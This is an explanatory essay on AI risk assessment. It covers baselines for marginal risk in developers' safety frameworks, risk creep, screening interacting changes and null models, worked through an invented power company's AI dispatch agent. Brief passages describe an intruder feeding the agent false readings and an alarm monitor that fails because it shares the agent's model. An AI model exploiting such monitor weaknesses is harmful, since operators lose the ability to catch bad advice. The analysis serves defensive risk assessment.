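The electricity company could produce all of these after the developer has finished its tests. It might let the agent compute for longer during storms, connect it to the software that controls the grid, and give it a detailed map of the network with twenty years of outage records. The developer has never seen that map. An attacker who steals the map also gets an asset gain.

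Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from what they call diffusion effects, meaning the combined results of wide deployment. No test of a single model can predict those. They also consider the objection that the base model may remain the main limit on what a system can do. They accept that testing models is still useful, and argue only that other kinds of oversight should complement it. For an assessor, their most practical suggestion is to test what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. The company's list should therefore record who will use each system, with which tools and data, and from what date.

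Such a list is hard to write. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list what an AI system depends on, or to record who is responsible where one supplier's part meets another's, and that this leaves blind spots at those points. They mention one proposal, an "AI bill of materials" modelled on a list of parts. The list also goes out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers retest the affected parts after any material change in training data, architecture, tools, agent abilities or form of release. If the provider replaces the model behind the dispatch agent in August, the company should reopen its assessment, even though its own staff have changed nothing.

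### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the change − risk in the baseline

The result can vary tenfold with the choice of baseline. Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new model raises the yearly chance that criminals will shut down a typical hospital's computers. With invented numbers, the answer might look like this:

| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Risk after the release | Marginal risk |
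|---|---|---|---|
| The world before modern AI | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| The world with the developer's last model | 13% | 15% | 2 points |
| The world after a competitor released a similar model | 14% | 15% | 1 point |

The hospital's risk is 15% in every row. A reader who sees only "a marginal risk of one percentage point" can't tell whether the hospital is fairly safe or in serious danger.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the first row's baseline pre-AI. It describes a world without modern AI systems, for example with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies do not consistently specify which baseline they use. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could let every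 new model look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They ask developers to state their baseline, to be more open about risk factors, and to prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

Companies' policies use different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared the policies in June 2025. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before counting safeguards. Microsoft and Amazon compared a model with the tools people could already get. Several companies also allowed themselves to consider competitors when deciding how strong their safeguards had to be.

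*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI, 2025) examined that last practice. As of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy at the time said that the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's policy allowed this only if the company rigorously confirmed the competitor's position, judged that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, announced the change, and remained more protective than the competitor.

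Google DeepMind's framework shows how hard these clauses can be to interpret. Its September 2025 version dropped a sentence that had made adoption of its protocols depend on what other organisations did, though Williams and colleagues note that the company could still relax security for a model no more capable than public ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) judges the same version more harshly, saying that it added formal permission to justify deployment by comparing marginal risk with competitors.

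Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies release models that could each help a terrorist succeed, neither model reaches the threshold, because the terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues compare the use of competitor baselines to the case of a worker who has been employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five liable.

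### Why assessors still use marginal risk

Marginal risk is still a reasonable idea despite these problems. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody has good data on their absolute probability. Williams and colleagues criticize competitor baselines but call marginal risk a sensible approach in general, because a comparison can be informative even when both probabilities are uncertain.

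A comparison can also be easier to make when nobody knows the right answer. In *MARIA*, a method from the Australian research organisation CSIRO, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose comparing an AI system with the process it replaces, because outcomes can be delayed, expensive to check or impossible to know. The electricity company may never learn the best dispatch decision for last Tuesday, but it can give its dispatch agent and its human operators the same past situations and see where they disagree. A supplier's assurance that its agent is no riskier than a rival's would be much less useful, because the company is replacing people.

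For intrusions, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) offers a more numerical method. The researchers take attack scenarios, from ordinary phishing to espionage, and first estimate a baseline risk with no significant use of AI. They break each attack into steps, drawing on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques, and link the steps in a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of one event depends on others. Then they raise the estimates to reflect attackers who make full use of AI, and the increase is the marginal risk. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the baseline estimates come from historical frequencies, incident reports and experts who review each scenario.

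That works as long as the historical data are relevant. By late 2026, recent incident data include attackers who use AI, while data from before 2023 describe older defences. A fixed pre-AI baseline therefore gets harder to estimate each year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that the approach applies differently to loss of control over AI, which has no pre-AI baseline.

Marginal risk also separates the effect of a decision from the existing risk. If a dangerous ability is already easy to obtain, withholding one more model may protect nobody, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues for models that anyone can download. The framework also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a standard fixed in 2023 could unfairly hold back careful developers while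 careless ones proceed, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The argument for a competitor baseline depends on facts that a developer may be unable to establish. According to Williams and colleagues, the developer has to show three things: that the other model has passed a capability threshold, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that weakening the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. Developers find it hard to measure even their own models, and competitors keep some safeguards secret. A developer under commercial pressure may also be too quick to conclude that a rival is careless.

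The total risk can rise because criminals may not know that the other model is more dangerous, or may find it hard to switch. Even with perfect information, they may get more from two models together than from either one. The risk of accidents depends on the number of users, so if two chatbots give bad medical advice instead of one, more people receive it. And if one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second could double that chance.

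Other industries do make relative comparisons. European transport regulators use a principle known by the French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety because a competitor had caused more deaths. Safety-critical industries often have absolute limits as well. Ziosi and colleagues cite Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The upper limit applies to a plant regardless of how risky other plants are.

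### Ten small releases

Marginal risk can mislead even if every estimate is right and no change affects another. Suppose that the yearly chance of some disaster is 1%. Ten model releases follow, each of which adds 0.1 percentage points, and the rule allows any release that adds no more than 0.2. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

| Release | Added since the previous release | Result | Added since the start | Result with a fixed baseline |
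|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | Passes | 0.1 | Passes |
| Second | 0.1 | Passes | 0.2 | Passes |
| Third | 0.1 | Passes | 0.3 | Fails |
| Tenth | 0.1 | Passes | 1.0 | Fails |

If R₀ is the starting risk and R₁₀ the risk after the tenth release, then

R₁₀ − R₀ = (R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = 10 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point

The yearly chance of disaster has doubled to 2%, even though every release was well within the limit. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and Williams and colleagues compare it to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. The total is the same whether one company makes all ten releases or ten companies make one each, but with ten companies it's less likely that anyone adds it up.

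A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. A developer whose release would add 0.3 points can split it into three releases of 0.1, and a limit of 0.05 just encourages smaller steps. Small increases are also harder to detect. If tests can only detect increases of 0.2 points or more, none of the ten releases will show an increase, and the total rise of one percentage point will go unnoticed. This weakens the main argument for marginal risk, that it is easier to measure, because it is easier when the difference is large and frequent small releases produce small differences.

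A fixed baseline would stop the third release. The drawback is that the third model's developer may be more careful than the first two and still find the allowance used up. Dividing the allowance among developers requires a limit for the whole sector, which no single developer can set. But a fixed baseline at least lets the disagreement about who should give way begin at 0.3 points instead of 1.

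### Two baselines for one company

The electricity company can set its baseline at January 1, when the yearly chance of a serious blackout is 1%. As before, either the agent or the staff cut alone would raise that chance to 2%, one percentage point above the baseline, and both together would raise it to 6%.

If the company instead updates its baseline after every change, the risk assigned to each change depends on the order. The agent arrives in March and adds one point. The staff cut, complete in June, then adds four. If the operators had left first, the agent would have added four. A moving baseline captures the effect of one change on the other but assigns all of that effect to the later change, which gives a manager who wants a project approved a reason to get it in first. The company should therefore report the year's total against the January 1 baseline as well as each addition.

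An assessment of a particular decision also needs to compare the future with the change to the future without it. The future without the change is different from the world on January 1, and is known in US environmental reviews as the "no action alternative". The Department of the Interior (2026) now encourages its bureaus to include this alternative but does not require it, reasoning that they can describe effects as changes to current conditions instead. Current conditions would be a poor baseline for the electricity company, because the attackers and the data centre will come whatever the board decides about the agent. Both therefore belong in the future without the agent.

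The staff cut is different because the company planned to leave the posts empty only in the expectation that the agent would do part of the work. If the board rejects the agent, the company will probably have to hire operators, so the future without the agent has no staff cut either. If we leave aside the attackers and the data centre for now, the board is choosing between a 1% risk and a 6% risk, even though its managers submitted two proposals that each appeared to add one percentage point.

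## Finding the combinations that deserve study

The electricity company's four changes can combine in eleven ways: six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. An assessor could think about all of them in a day. A regulator with twenty changes on its list would face more than a million combinations, so it would need a way to pick out the few worth studying and a reason to drop the rest.

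### How quickly combinations multiply

A set of n changes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each change can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. The number of larger groups grows much faster as n increases.

| Changes | Pairs | Groups of three | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

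If each assessment takes an hour, a team would need about five working weeks for the 190 pairs and more than half a year for the groups of three. Assessors therefore usually check every pair but only some of the larger groups. This can miss the dangerous groups of three in which no pair looks dangerous.

### Looking for a mechanism in each pair

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, describe a procedure for checking pairs. Probabilistic risk assessment comes from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and estimate how likely and how severe each one is. The adapted version covers a single AI system. The assessor first divides the system into "aspects" of four kinds: capabilities such as planning, domain knowledge such as biochemistry, affordances such as internet access,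 and impact domains, the areas of life where harm would occur. The analysis of interactions then goes as follows:

1. Examine each aspect alone. Hold the others fixed and ask what harm becomes possible if this one is as strong as it could plausibly get.
2. Pair the aspect with each of the others on a grid. Ask whether the two together could open a path to harm that neither opens alone, amplify an existing risk, or transform it into a different kind of risk.
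3. If so, write a new scenario that explains how the interaction works, and trace the steps from the system to the harm.
4. Estimate the scenario's severity on a scale of six levels and its likelihood on a scale of nine, and record the evidence and assumptions.
5. For groups of three or more, don't work through every combination. Start from catalogues of known threats and from new ones that experts can imagine.

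Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a system that reasons well, knows a lot about cybersecurity and has privileged access to a network. Such a system could plan attacks that would be impossible with only two of these attributes.

Tracing the steps is the most useful part, because it shows where one change affects another. Take the electricity company's agent and its staff cut. A blackout from bad advice requires two things to happen:

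P(blackout from bad advice) = P(dangerous advice) × P(nobody catches it | dangerous advice)

Suppose the agent has a 10% chance each year of giving advice that would cause a serious blackout if followed. If experienced operators would miss it one time in ten, the agent adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of a blackout. If the remaining staff would miss it four times in ten, the agent adds four. The staff cut changes only the chance that someone catches the bad advice, so that is what the company needs to measure.

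There is little evidence that the procedure works. Specialists in high-consequence risks reviewed it and liked how it breaks complex scenarios into steps, but wanted exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. When the paper appeared, its spreadsheet was an alpha version in initial user testing, and the case studies were still to come. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the risk estimates may not be perfectly reproducible. They report no trial in which teams with the grid found more real interactions than teams without it. Researchers could run such a trial by giving both teams only what people knew before a past accident and checking which team lists the combination that caused it.

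The spreadsheet also shows the highest risk level found for each group of aspects. This stops an average from hiding the worst scenario, but a group with ten scenarios at that level gets the same result as a group with one, so the assessor has to add up accumulating risks separately. The procedure covers the aspects of one AI system, and nobody has tested extending it to staff cuts and data centres.

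*A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Nicholas Simpson and colleagues, 2021) starts from four determinants of risk: the hazard, the exposure of people and property to it, their vulnerability, and people's responses to climate change. It then describes three levels of complexity. At the simplest level, one driver of each determinant interacts with the others, as when a heatwave reaches a city with many elderly residents. At the second level, several drivers combine within a determinant. At the highest level, whole risks affect one another.

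Simpson and colleagues include responses, which is useful for the electricity company because a response to one change can be the next problem. The company is leaving operators' posts empty partly because it is getting an agent. An assessor who looks only at the AI system could miss that link. But Simpson and colleagues help more with classifying interactions than with selecting them, so an assessor with 190 pairs would still need a rule for dropping most of them.

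### Asking experts to score every pair

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact matrices in the 1960s to forecast events that affect one another. The analyst lists the same events along the top and side of a grid, and experts estimate how much each event would change the probability of each of the others. Each pair needs two estimates, because an intrusion may make bad advice more likely without the reverse being true. Four events therefore need 12 estimates, and 20 events need 380.

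Filling in a whole grid makes people consider dull pairs that they would otherwise skip. If the experts answer in probabilities, the analyst can also check them for contradictions, because for any events A and B

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that an intruder reaches the control network this year, a 10% chance that the agent gives dangerous advice, and a 30% chance of dangerous advice if there is an intrusion. The chance of both is then 20% × 30%, or 6%. If the agent gives dangerous advice, the chance of an intrusion in the same year is therefore 6% ÷ 10%, or 60%. If the expert has written 20% in the cell for that probability, at least one of the answers is wrong.

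Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. Many versions also replace probabilities with scores, for example from −3 to +3, which nobody can check in the same way because a score of 2 has no fixed meaning. An average score of 2.4 from twelve people who have never seen the two changes together is still a guess. A board may easily mistake such averages for measurements once software has ranked them and drawn a network with thick and thin lines.

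Formulas can create the same impression. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a common national-security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, but warns that it is a heuristic and should not be taken literally. The three factors aren't independent, because attackers adapt to defences. Multiplying three separate scores leaves out that dependence, which a joint assessment is meant to find.

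Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands to avoid false precision, most of which differ in likelihood by a factor of ten or more. Such bands are sensible for events without precedent, but they can hide an interaction. The agent alone brings the company's yearly risk to 2%, and adding the staff cut raises it to 6%. Both figures fall between 1% and 10%, so they would get the same likelihood level, although the first is within the board's limit and the second is three times the limit. At this stage, a sentence explaining how two changes interact is more useful than a score, because an engineer can disagree with it or test it.

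### What experts have rated so far

The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks considered them separately. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, each rating only the risks within their expertise. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

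The experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimate, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates for these two risks fell to about 12%, but every risk remained at 5% or more.

We can infer little from these ratings about the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If all the catastrophes always struck together, it would be no higher than the largest single rating, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. They also did not ask how one risk would change another. Covering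 every pair among 24 risks would mean assessing 276 pairs, which would be a lot of work for any panel.

The ratings probably reflect some interactions anyway. One of the 24 risks is competition between developers, which the study defines partly by its tendency to make them release unsafe systems. An expert who rated it highly may have been thinking of cyberattacks or accidents that also count under other risks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the "dangerous capabilities" category overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", since AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to both. An assessor who paired these two categories could mistake the double counting for an interaction.

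The categories are also too broad for a single company. According to MIT's web page for the project, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts rated 14 sectors, one of which grouped power companies with shops and transport firms. The electricity company can use the study to check whether its list omits an important kind of risk, but it will have to work out the interactions itself.

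The Federation of American Scientists looked at combinations directly. Its report, which grew out of a project with six roundtables, describes how AI could worsen biological, nuclear and radiological, cyber and information risks, along with the possibility that people lose control of AI. For example, AI could speed up the design and spread of a pathogen until detection and response can't keep up.

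Most of these scenarios combine AI with one other danger. The four other dangers each pair with AI, but they also form six pairs with one another, which the report covers less evenly. It describes three ways a conflict could spread between domains. A strike on a conventional target could look like an attack on nuclear forces, a cyberattack could provoke a military response, and disinformation could distort how leaders interpret either one. These mechanisms are plausible, but the report doesn't estimate their probabilities. It uses its worst cases as stress tests, which are useful for finding weak points but not for estimating which combinations are most common.

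Vivid dangers can distract people from ordinary ones. Saeri and colleagues also had all the experts pick the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on that list, but twentieth by severity when the relevant specialists rated each risk. The rankings may differ because people outside the specialty readily notice overreliance, or because the severity scale missed some of its harms. An assessor who asks colleagues for the most worrying pairs may therefore get a different list from one who works through the grid.

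### The electricity company's six pairs

The invented company has few enough changes that its assessor can fill in the whole grid. The assessor writes a sentence for each pair and gives no scores.

| Pair | Decision | Mechanism, or reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent and staff cut | Keep | Fewer experienced operators are there to catch the agent's mistakes |
| AI agent and data centre | Keep | The agent's records contain no customer this large whose demand can change within seconds, so its advice may be worst during a swing |
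| AI agent and intrusion attempts | Keep | An intruder could feed the agent false readings, which may also fool the alarm monitor because it runs on the same model |
| Staff cut and intrusion attempts | Keep | After an intrusion, staff may have to run the grid by hand, and fewer of them know how |
| Staff cut and data centre | Drop | Automatic equipment responds to demand swings before any operator could |
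| Data centre and intrusion attempts | Drop | The data centre has no link to the control network, and a physical device limits how fast its demand can change |

The two pairs with intruders create different dangers. The agent gives an intruder a new way to cause a blackout, so the company could remove that danger by keeping the agent off the control network. The staff cut only makes it harder to recover from an attack, and such attacks have happened before. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to operate switches by hand. A company whose remaining staff had never done that would probably take longer.

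Both reasons for dropping a pair depend on facts that can change. If the data centre later agrees to let the company's software reduce the centre's demand in an emergency, the two networks will be connected and the assessor should put that pair back. The register should record why each pair was dropped, so that whoever signs such a contract can see which pairs the contract affects.

### Groups of three that look safe in pairs

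Suppose a system has three safeguards, any one of which is enough to prevent an accident. An accident happens only if all three are lost, so an assessor who checks the loss of every pair will find nothing. Pairwise checks are therefore least reliable for well-protected systems such as power grids, which usually have several layers of defence.

The electricity company has a milder version of this problem. Three things can stop a bad dispatch decision from causing a blackout: an experienced operator notices it, the alarm monitor detects it, or spare generating capacity covers the shortfall. The staff cut weakens the first safeguard. The monitor becomes less reliable when it shares a model with the agent that gave the advice, and the data centre uses up some of the spare capacity. Any two of these changes leave one safeguard at full strength, but all three together leave none. The assessor had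 a good reason to drop the staff cut and the data centre as a pair, but still needs to study them together with the agent.

A better way to find such groups is to work backwards from the accident. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend doing this as well as working forwards from the AI system, because each direction can reveal paths the other misses. The assessor lists every safeguard that would have to fail, notes which changes weaken each one, and keeps any set of changes that weakens them all, whatever its size. This takes much less time than checking 1,140 groups of three, but the assessor must know what the safeguards are.

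The assessor can also use the schedule of changes to choose combinations. Once the data centre opens in September, all four changes will be in place. That combination belongs on the list even if nobody can think of a special mechanism for it, because the company will be in that situation. The assessor can use the pairs to work out what to look for there. The staff cut and the data centre will never occur by themselves unless the board changes its plans.

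### If everything interacts

One objection is that everything interacts with everything else, so no list of combinations can be complete. Forecasters disagree about how far this is true of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, those who attributed a larger share of global catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI was becoming entangled with every route to catastrophe. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI rejected that premise and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own.

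An interaction can be real and still make no difference to a decision. For example, the data centre will probably make the staff canteen busier, but that wouldn't change what the board does. A pair of changes deserves study if someone can explain how one affects the other, the two will overlap during the period, and the effect could be large enough to change the board's decision. The assessor can then rank the remaining pairs by how much a study might save and stop when the next study would cost more than it is likely to be worth.

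The objection is still partly right, because many small interactions can add up. Suppose a regulator studies 20 of its 190 pairs and drops the other 170 because each would add only 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk. Together they could add 1.7 points, most of a 2% limit. The ten small releases posed the same problem. The regulator can write down a cautious upper estimate for each dropped pair and include the sum in the final figure. If the sum is too large, it can study more of the dropped pairs.

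The regulator should also have a second team recheck a random sample of the dropped pairs without seeing the first team's reasons. If the second team would have kept several of them, the first screening was too strict. If it finds no mistakes in a sample of 20, the other 150 dropped pairs could still include about 20 that deserved study. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty, and tests that vary many changes at once can sometimes reveal interactions that neither team imagined.

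## Stating what the separate effects would predict

Once the electricity company has picked a combination to study, its assessor needs to compare the result with a prediction of the combined effect if the changes didn't interact. The rule for making that prediction is called a null model, and "worse than the sum of its parts" has no definite meaning without one. An effect larger than predicted is synergy and a smaller one is antagonism, so the same test result can be either, depending on the null model.

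Suppose the company tests its AI agent and its staff cut, separately and together, in a control-room simulator, with these illustrative results. With neither change, the operators correctly handle every disturbance, such as a line tripping or a generator stopping. They mishandle 30% of disturbances with the agent alone, 40% with the staff cut alone, and 62% with both.

### Three predictions from the same two numbers

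Take 100 disturbances. The agent leads operators to mishandle 30 of them and the staff cut leads them to mishandle 40. If neither change affects what the other does, the combined number depends only on how many disturbances are on both lists. With a for the agent's effect and b for the staff cut's, the three most common null models are:

| Null model | Formula | Disturbances on both lists | Prediction | A result of 62% is |
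|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | a + b | None | 70% | Antagonism |
| Multiplicative, or independent action | a + b − ab | 12, as expected by chance | 58% | Synergy |
| Dominance | The larger of a and b | All 30 | 40% | Synergy |

The additive model fits changes that cause trouble in different situations, and it fits expected losses in dollars. But it can give impossible answers for probabilities. In *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, Dey and Koops (2021) give the example of two stressors that separately kill 55% and 50% of a population, which adds up to 105%. The model also assumes that individuals sensitive to one stressor resist the other, and Dey and Koops know of no empirical research that supports this.

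The multiplicative model goes back to Chester Bliss, who in 1939 treated death by poison as a chance event. An animal has to survive both poisons, so Bliss multiplied the chances of survival. Under this model, operators here would handle 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of disturbances correctly and mishandle 58%. The model suits yes-or-no outcomes when a disturbance affected by one change is no more or less likely to be affected by the other. It fails if some disturbances are harder than others, because both changes would then tend to spoil the same hard cases. The correct prediction for the mishandled share would be below 58%, and an assessor who used 58% could overlook a real synergy.

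Dominance applies when the stronger change leaves nothing for the weaker one to harm. Plant scientists use it because the scarcest nutrient can limit growth even when the others are plentiful. Dominance always gives the lowest of the three predictions, so an assessor who uses it without a good reason will find synergy in almost every case.

Since the overlap could be anything from 0 to 30 disturbances, any result from 40% to 70% is possible without an interaction. The observed 62% would need an overlap of eight. The company can check this by replaying the same 100 disturbances under each condition. An ecologist can't do the same, because a fish that dies under one condition can't be tested under another. If 12 disturbances go wrong under each change alone, the two changes separately account for 58, and at least four of the 62 went wrong only when both changes were present. A single replay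 wouldn't settle it, though, because operators vary from one run to the next.

### When two changes add to the same load

The three formulas combine effects. Concentration addition combines the amounts of two stressors first and then works out the effect of the total. Loewe and Muischnek proposed it in 1926 for chemicals that act on the same biological target, so that one is in effect a diluted form of the other. If f(A) is the effect of an amount A of the first chemical, then

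joint effect = f(A + γB)

where γ (gamma) converts an amount B of the second chemical into the equivalent amount of the first.

Operators' attention works in a similar way. Suppose they miss 1% of alarms when 20 arrive each hour, 2% at 30 an hour and 15% at 40. The data centre adds ten alarms an hour. The agent asks operators to check five recommendations an hour, each taking as long as two alarms, so γ is 2 and the agent adds the equivalent of ten alarms. Either change alone raises the share of missed alarms from 1% to 2%. With both changes, adding the effects gives a prediction of 3%, but adding the loads gives the equivalent of 40 alarms an hour and a prediction of 15%.

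If operators do miss 15%, the result is a large synergy under the additive model and no interaction under concentration addition. Pirotta, Thomas and colleagues (2022) warn in *Understanding the combined effects of multiple stressors* that researchers sometimes attribute a sudden collapse to complex interactions when the system has only reached the steep part of a curve like this one.

The drawback of concentration addition is that someone has to measure how the effect changes with dose. Cedergreen, Pedersen and Fredensborg (2023), in *Quantifying synergistic interactions*, could not use it in their review of insects and other arthropods exposed to both chemicals and parasites, because few parasite studies had recorded effects over a range of doses. Its assumption of a shared target may matter less than it seems, because it also accurately predicts the toxicity of chemicals with different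 targets, according to Cedergreen (2014) in *Quantifying Synergy*. It tends to predict slightly larger effects than independent action does, which is one reason regulators usually prefer it.

### How the scale of measurement changes the answer

In the simulator, nothing went wrong before the changes. The company's blackout risk is different because it starts at 1%, then rises to 2% with either change alone and 6% with both. An assessor can combine the separate effects in at least three ways:

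- Add the extra percentage points: 1% + 1% + 1% = 3%.
- Multiply the chances of avoiding a blackout: 0.98 × 0.98 ÷ 0.99 = 97%, which leaves a risk of about 3%.
- Multiply the risks: each change doubles the risk, so both together quadruple it to 4%.

The last two calculations are both called "multiplicative" but give different predictions. Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, explain that only the one that multiplies chances of survival, here the chances of avoiding a blackout, matches the assumption that sensitivities are unrelated. A result of 3.5% would be synergy by one method and antagonism by another. The company's 6% is above all three predictions, so it counts as synergy whichever one the assessor picks. Adding points and multiplying the chances of avoidance give almost the same answer because the product of the two effects,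 ab, is tiny when both are small.

Analysts can also switch null models without noticing. A standard analysis of variance tests the additive model, but it tests the multiplicative one if the analyst first takes logarithms of the data, a common way to make them fit the method's assumptions. Pimentel and colleagues cite an earlier finding that in about a third of the marine studies in one review, researchers had taken logarithms and then discussed interactions as if the null model were additive. Logistic regression, often used for yes-or-no outcomes, has another null model because it adds effects on the scale of log odds.

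Pimentel and colleagues propose choosing the statistical model separately from the null model. The analyst fits whichever statistical model suits the data, uses it to predict the outcome in all four conditions, and compares the predictions under the chosen null model. They simulated 10,000 datasets for each combination of null model and study design, and the method's rate of falsely detecting an interaction ranged from 0.8% to 7.6%, against a target of 5%.

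### When one change helps and the other harms

An AI agent may well reduce mistakes. Suppose that in another simulation, operators mishandle 20% of disturbances at the start, 10% with a better agent, 35% with the staff cut, and 30% with both. The separate effects are −10 and +15 percentage points, so the additive model predicts a rise of 5 points, to 25%. The 30% result is worse than that prediction but better than the 35% with the staff cut alone.

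Crain and colleagues would have called this synergy. In their 2008 review of 170 marine studies, when two effects had opposite signs, they counted any outcome more negative than the sum as synergistic. Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei objected in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* (2015) that this label depends on how a researcher describes the outcome. In their example, nutrients speed up the decay of leaves in a stream, sediment slows it, and the two together speed it up more than nutrients alone. Under the 2008 rule, this result is synergistic if the researcher measures the leaf mass remaining, but antagonistic if the researcher measures the mass lost.

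Piggott and colleagues kept the additive model but made the labels depend on the size and direction of the combined effect. If the separate effects are +1 and −1, they call the outcome a synergy only when it is above +1 or below −1. Anything in between, other than the predicted zero, is an antagonism. Each label also has a plus or minus sign. A positive synergy is more positive than predicted and a negative synergy more negative, while a positive antagonism is less positive than predicted and a negative antagonism less negative. They also named a "mitigating synergism", in which two effects in the same direction produce a strong combined effect in the opposite direction. Relabelling the same 170 studies cut the share of synergies from 36% to 31%.

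Under Piggott and colleagues' scheme, the company has found antagonism, because part of the agent's benefit disappears when staff leave. That label suits leaf decay, where faster is neither better nor worse, but it could mislead a board that has been promised 25% and gets 30%. Piggott and colleagues accept that the older rule may be appropriate when one direction is plainly bad. Mishandled disturbances are plainly bad, so the company can keep that rule and call any harm above the prediction "synergy". It should still report all four percentages, since the board couldn't tell from either label that the agent's benefit has halved.

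### The cost of choosing the wrong null model

Dey and Koops tested how much the choice of null model matters by calculating deaths from two stressors under five models. Four were the ones described above. The fifth, stressor addition, assumes that each animal has a fixed total capacity for stress of all kinds. It converts both effects into general stress, adds them, and converts the total back into deaths.

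Across 250,000 simulated combinations of stressor strengths and response curves, the median gap between the highest and lowest predictions was 44 percentage points. In one example, separate death rates of 30% and 11% gave joint predictions from 30% to 78%. The median depends on the mix of cases in the simulation, which gave strong stressors as much weight as weak ones, so it is a poor guide to any particular pair. But it shows that two careful analysts can start with the same separate effects and reach very different conclusions.

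Dey and Koops found that no single model is always the most pessimistic, so a cautious assessor can't avoid the problem by always using the same one. Stressor addition gave the highest prediction most often, but which model was highest depended on the shapes of the response curves.

They then compared the models with 121 real experiments. In 29% of them, the result was within five percentage points of the additive prediction, and in 54% it was within the range of the five models' predictions. On average, addition underestimated mortality by eight points, while stressor addition overestimated it by about six. Errors in individual experiments were far larger, and stressor addition was sometimes wrong by more than 90 points in either direction.

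Dey and Koops therefore recommend reporting the range of predictions from all reasonable null models. A result outside the range suggests an interaction, but a result inside it doesn't rule one out, because a real interaction can produce a number that a model without interactions also predicts. The range is often too wide to help much with a decision, but an assessor who knows something about the system can narrow it by dropping models that don't fit. *Concurrent anthropogenic stressors affect plant–soil systems with different plant diversity levels* (2025) similarly compares treatments of two, five or eight stressors with additive, multiplicative and dominance predictions.

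The review by Cedergreen and colleagues shows that choosing between additive and multiplicative predictions can change the conclusion of a whole body of research. Across 1,064 combinations of a chemical and a parasite, deaths were on average 13 percentage points above the multiplicative prediction but about 1 point below the additive one. A reader who saw only the additive analysis would think that chemicals and parasites hardly interact. They argue that the multiplicative model is right for these data because the additive model would require either straight-line responses or opposite sensitivities, and they know of no evidence for either.

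### Measuring the size of a departure

"Synergy" says nothing about how large the departure is. Toxicologists measure it with the model deviation ratio, which Belden and colleagues introduced in 2007:

model deviation ratio = predicted concentration for a given effect ÷ observed concentration for that effect

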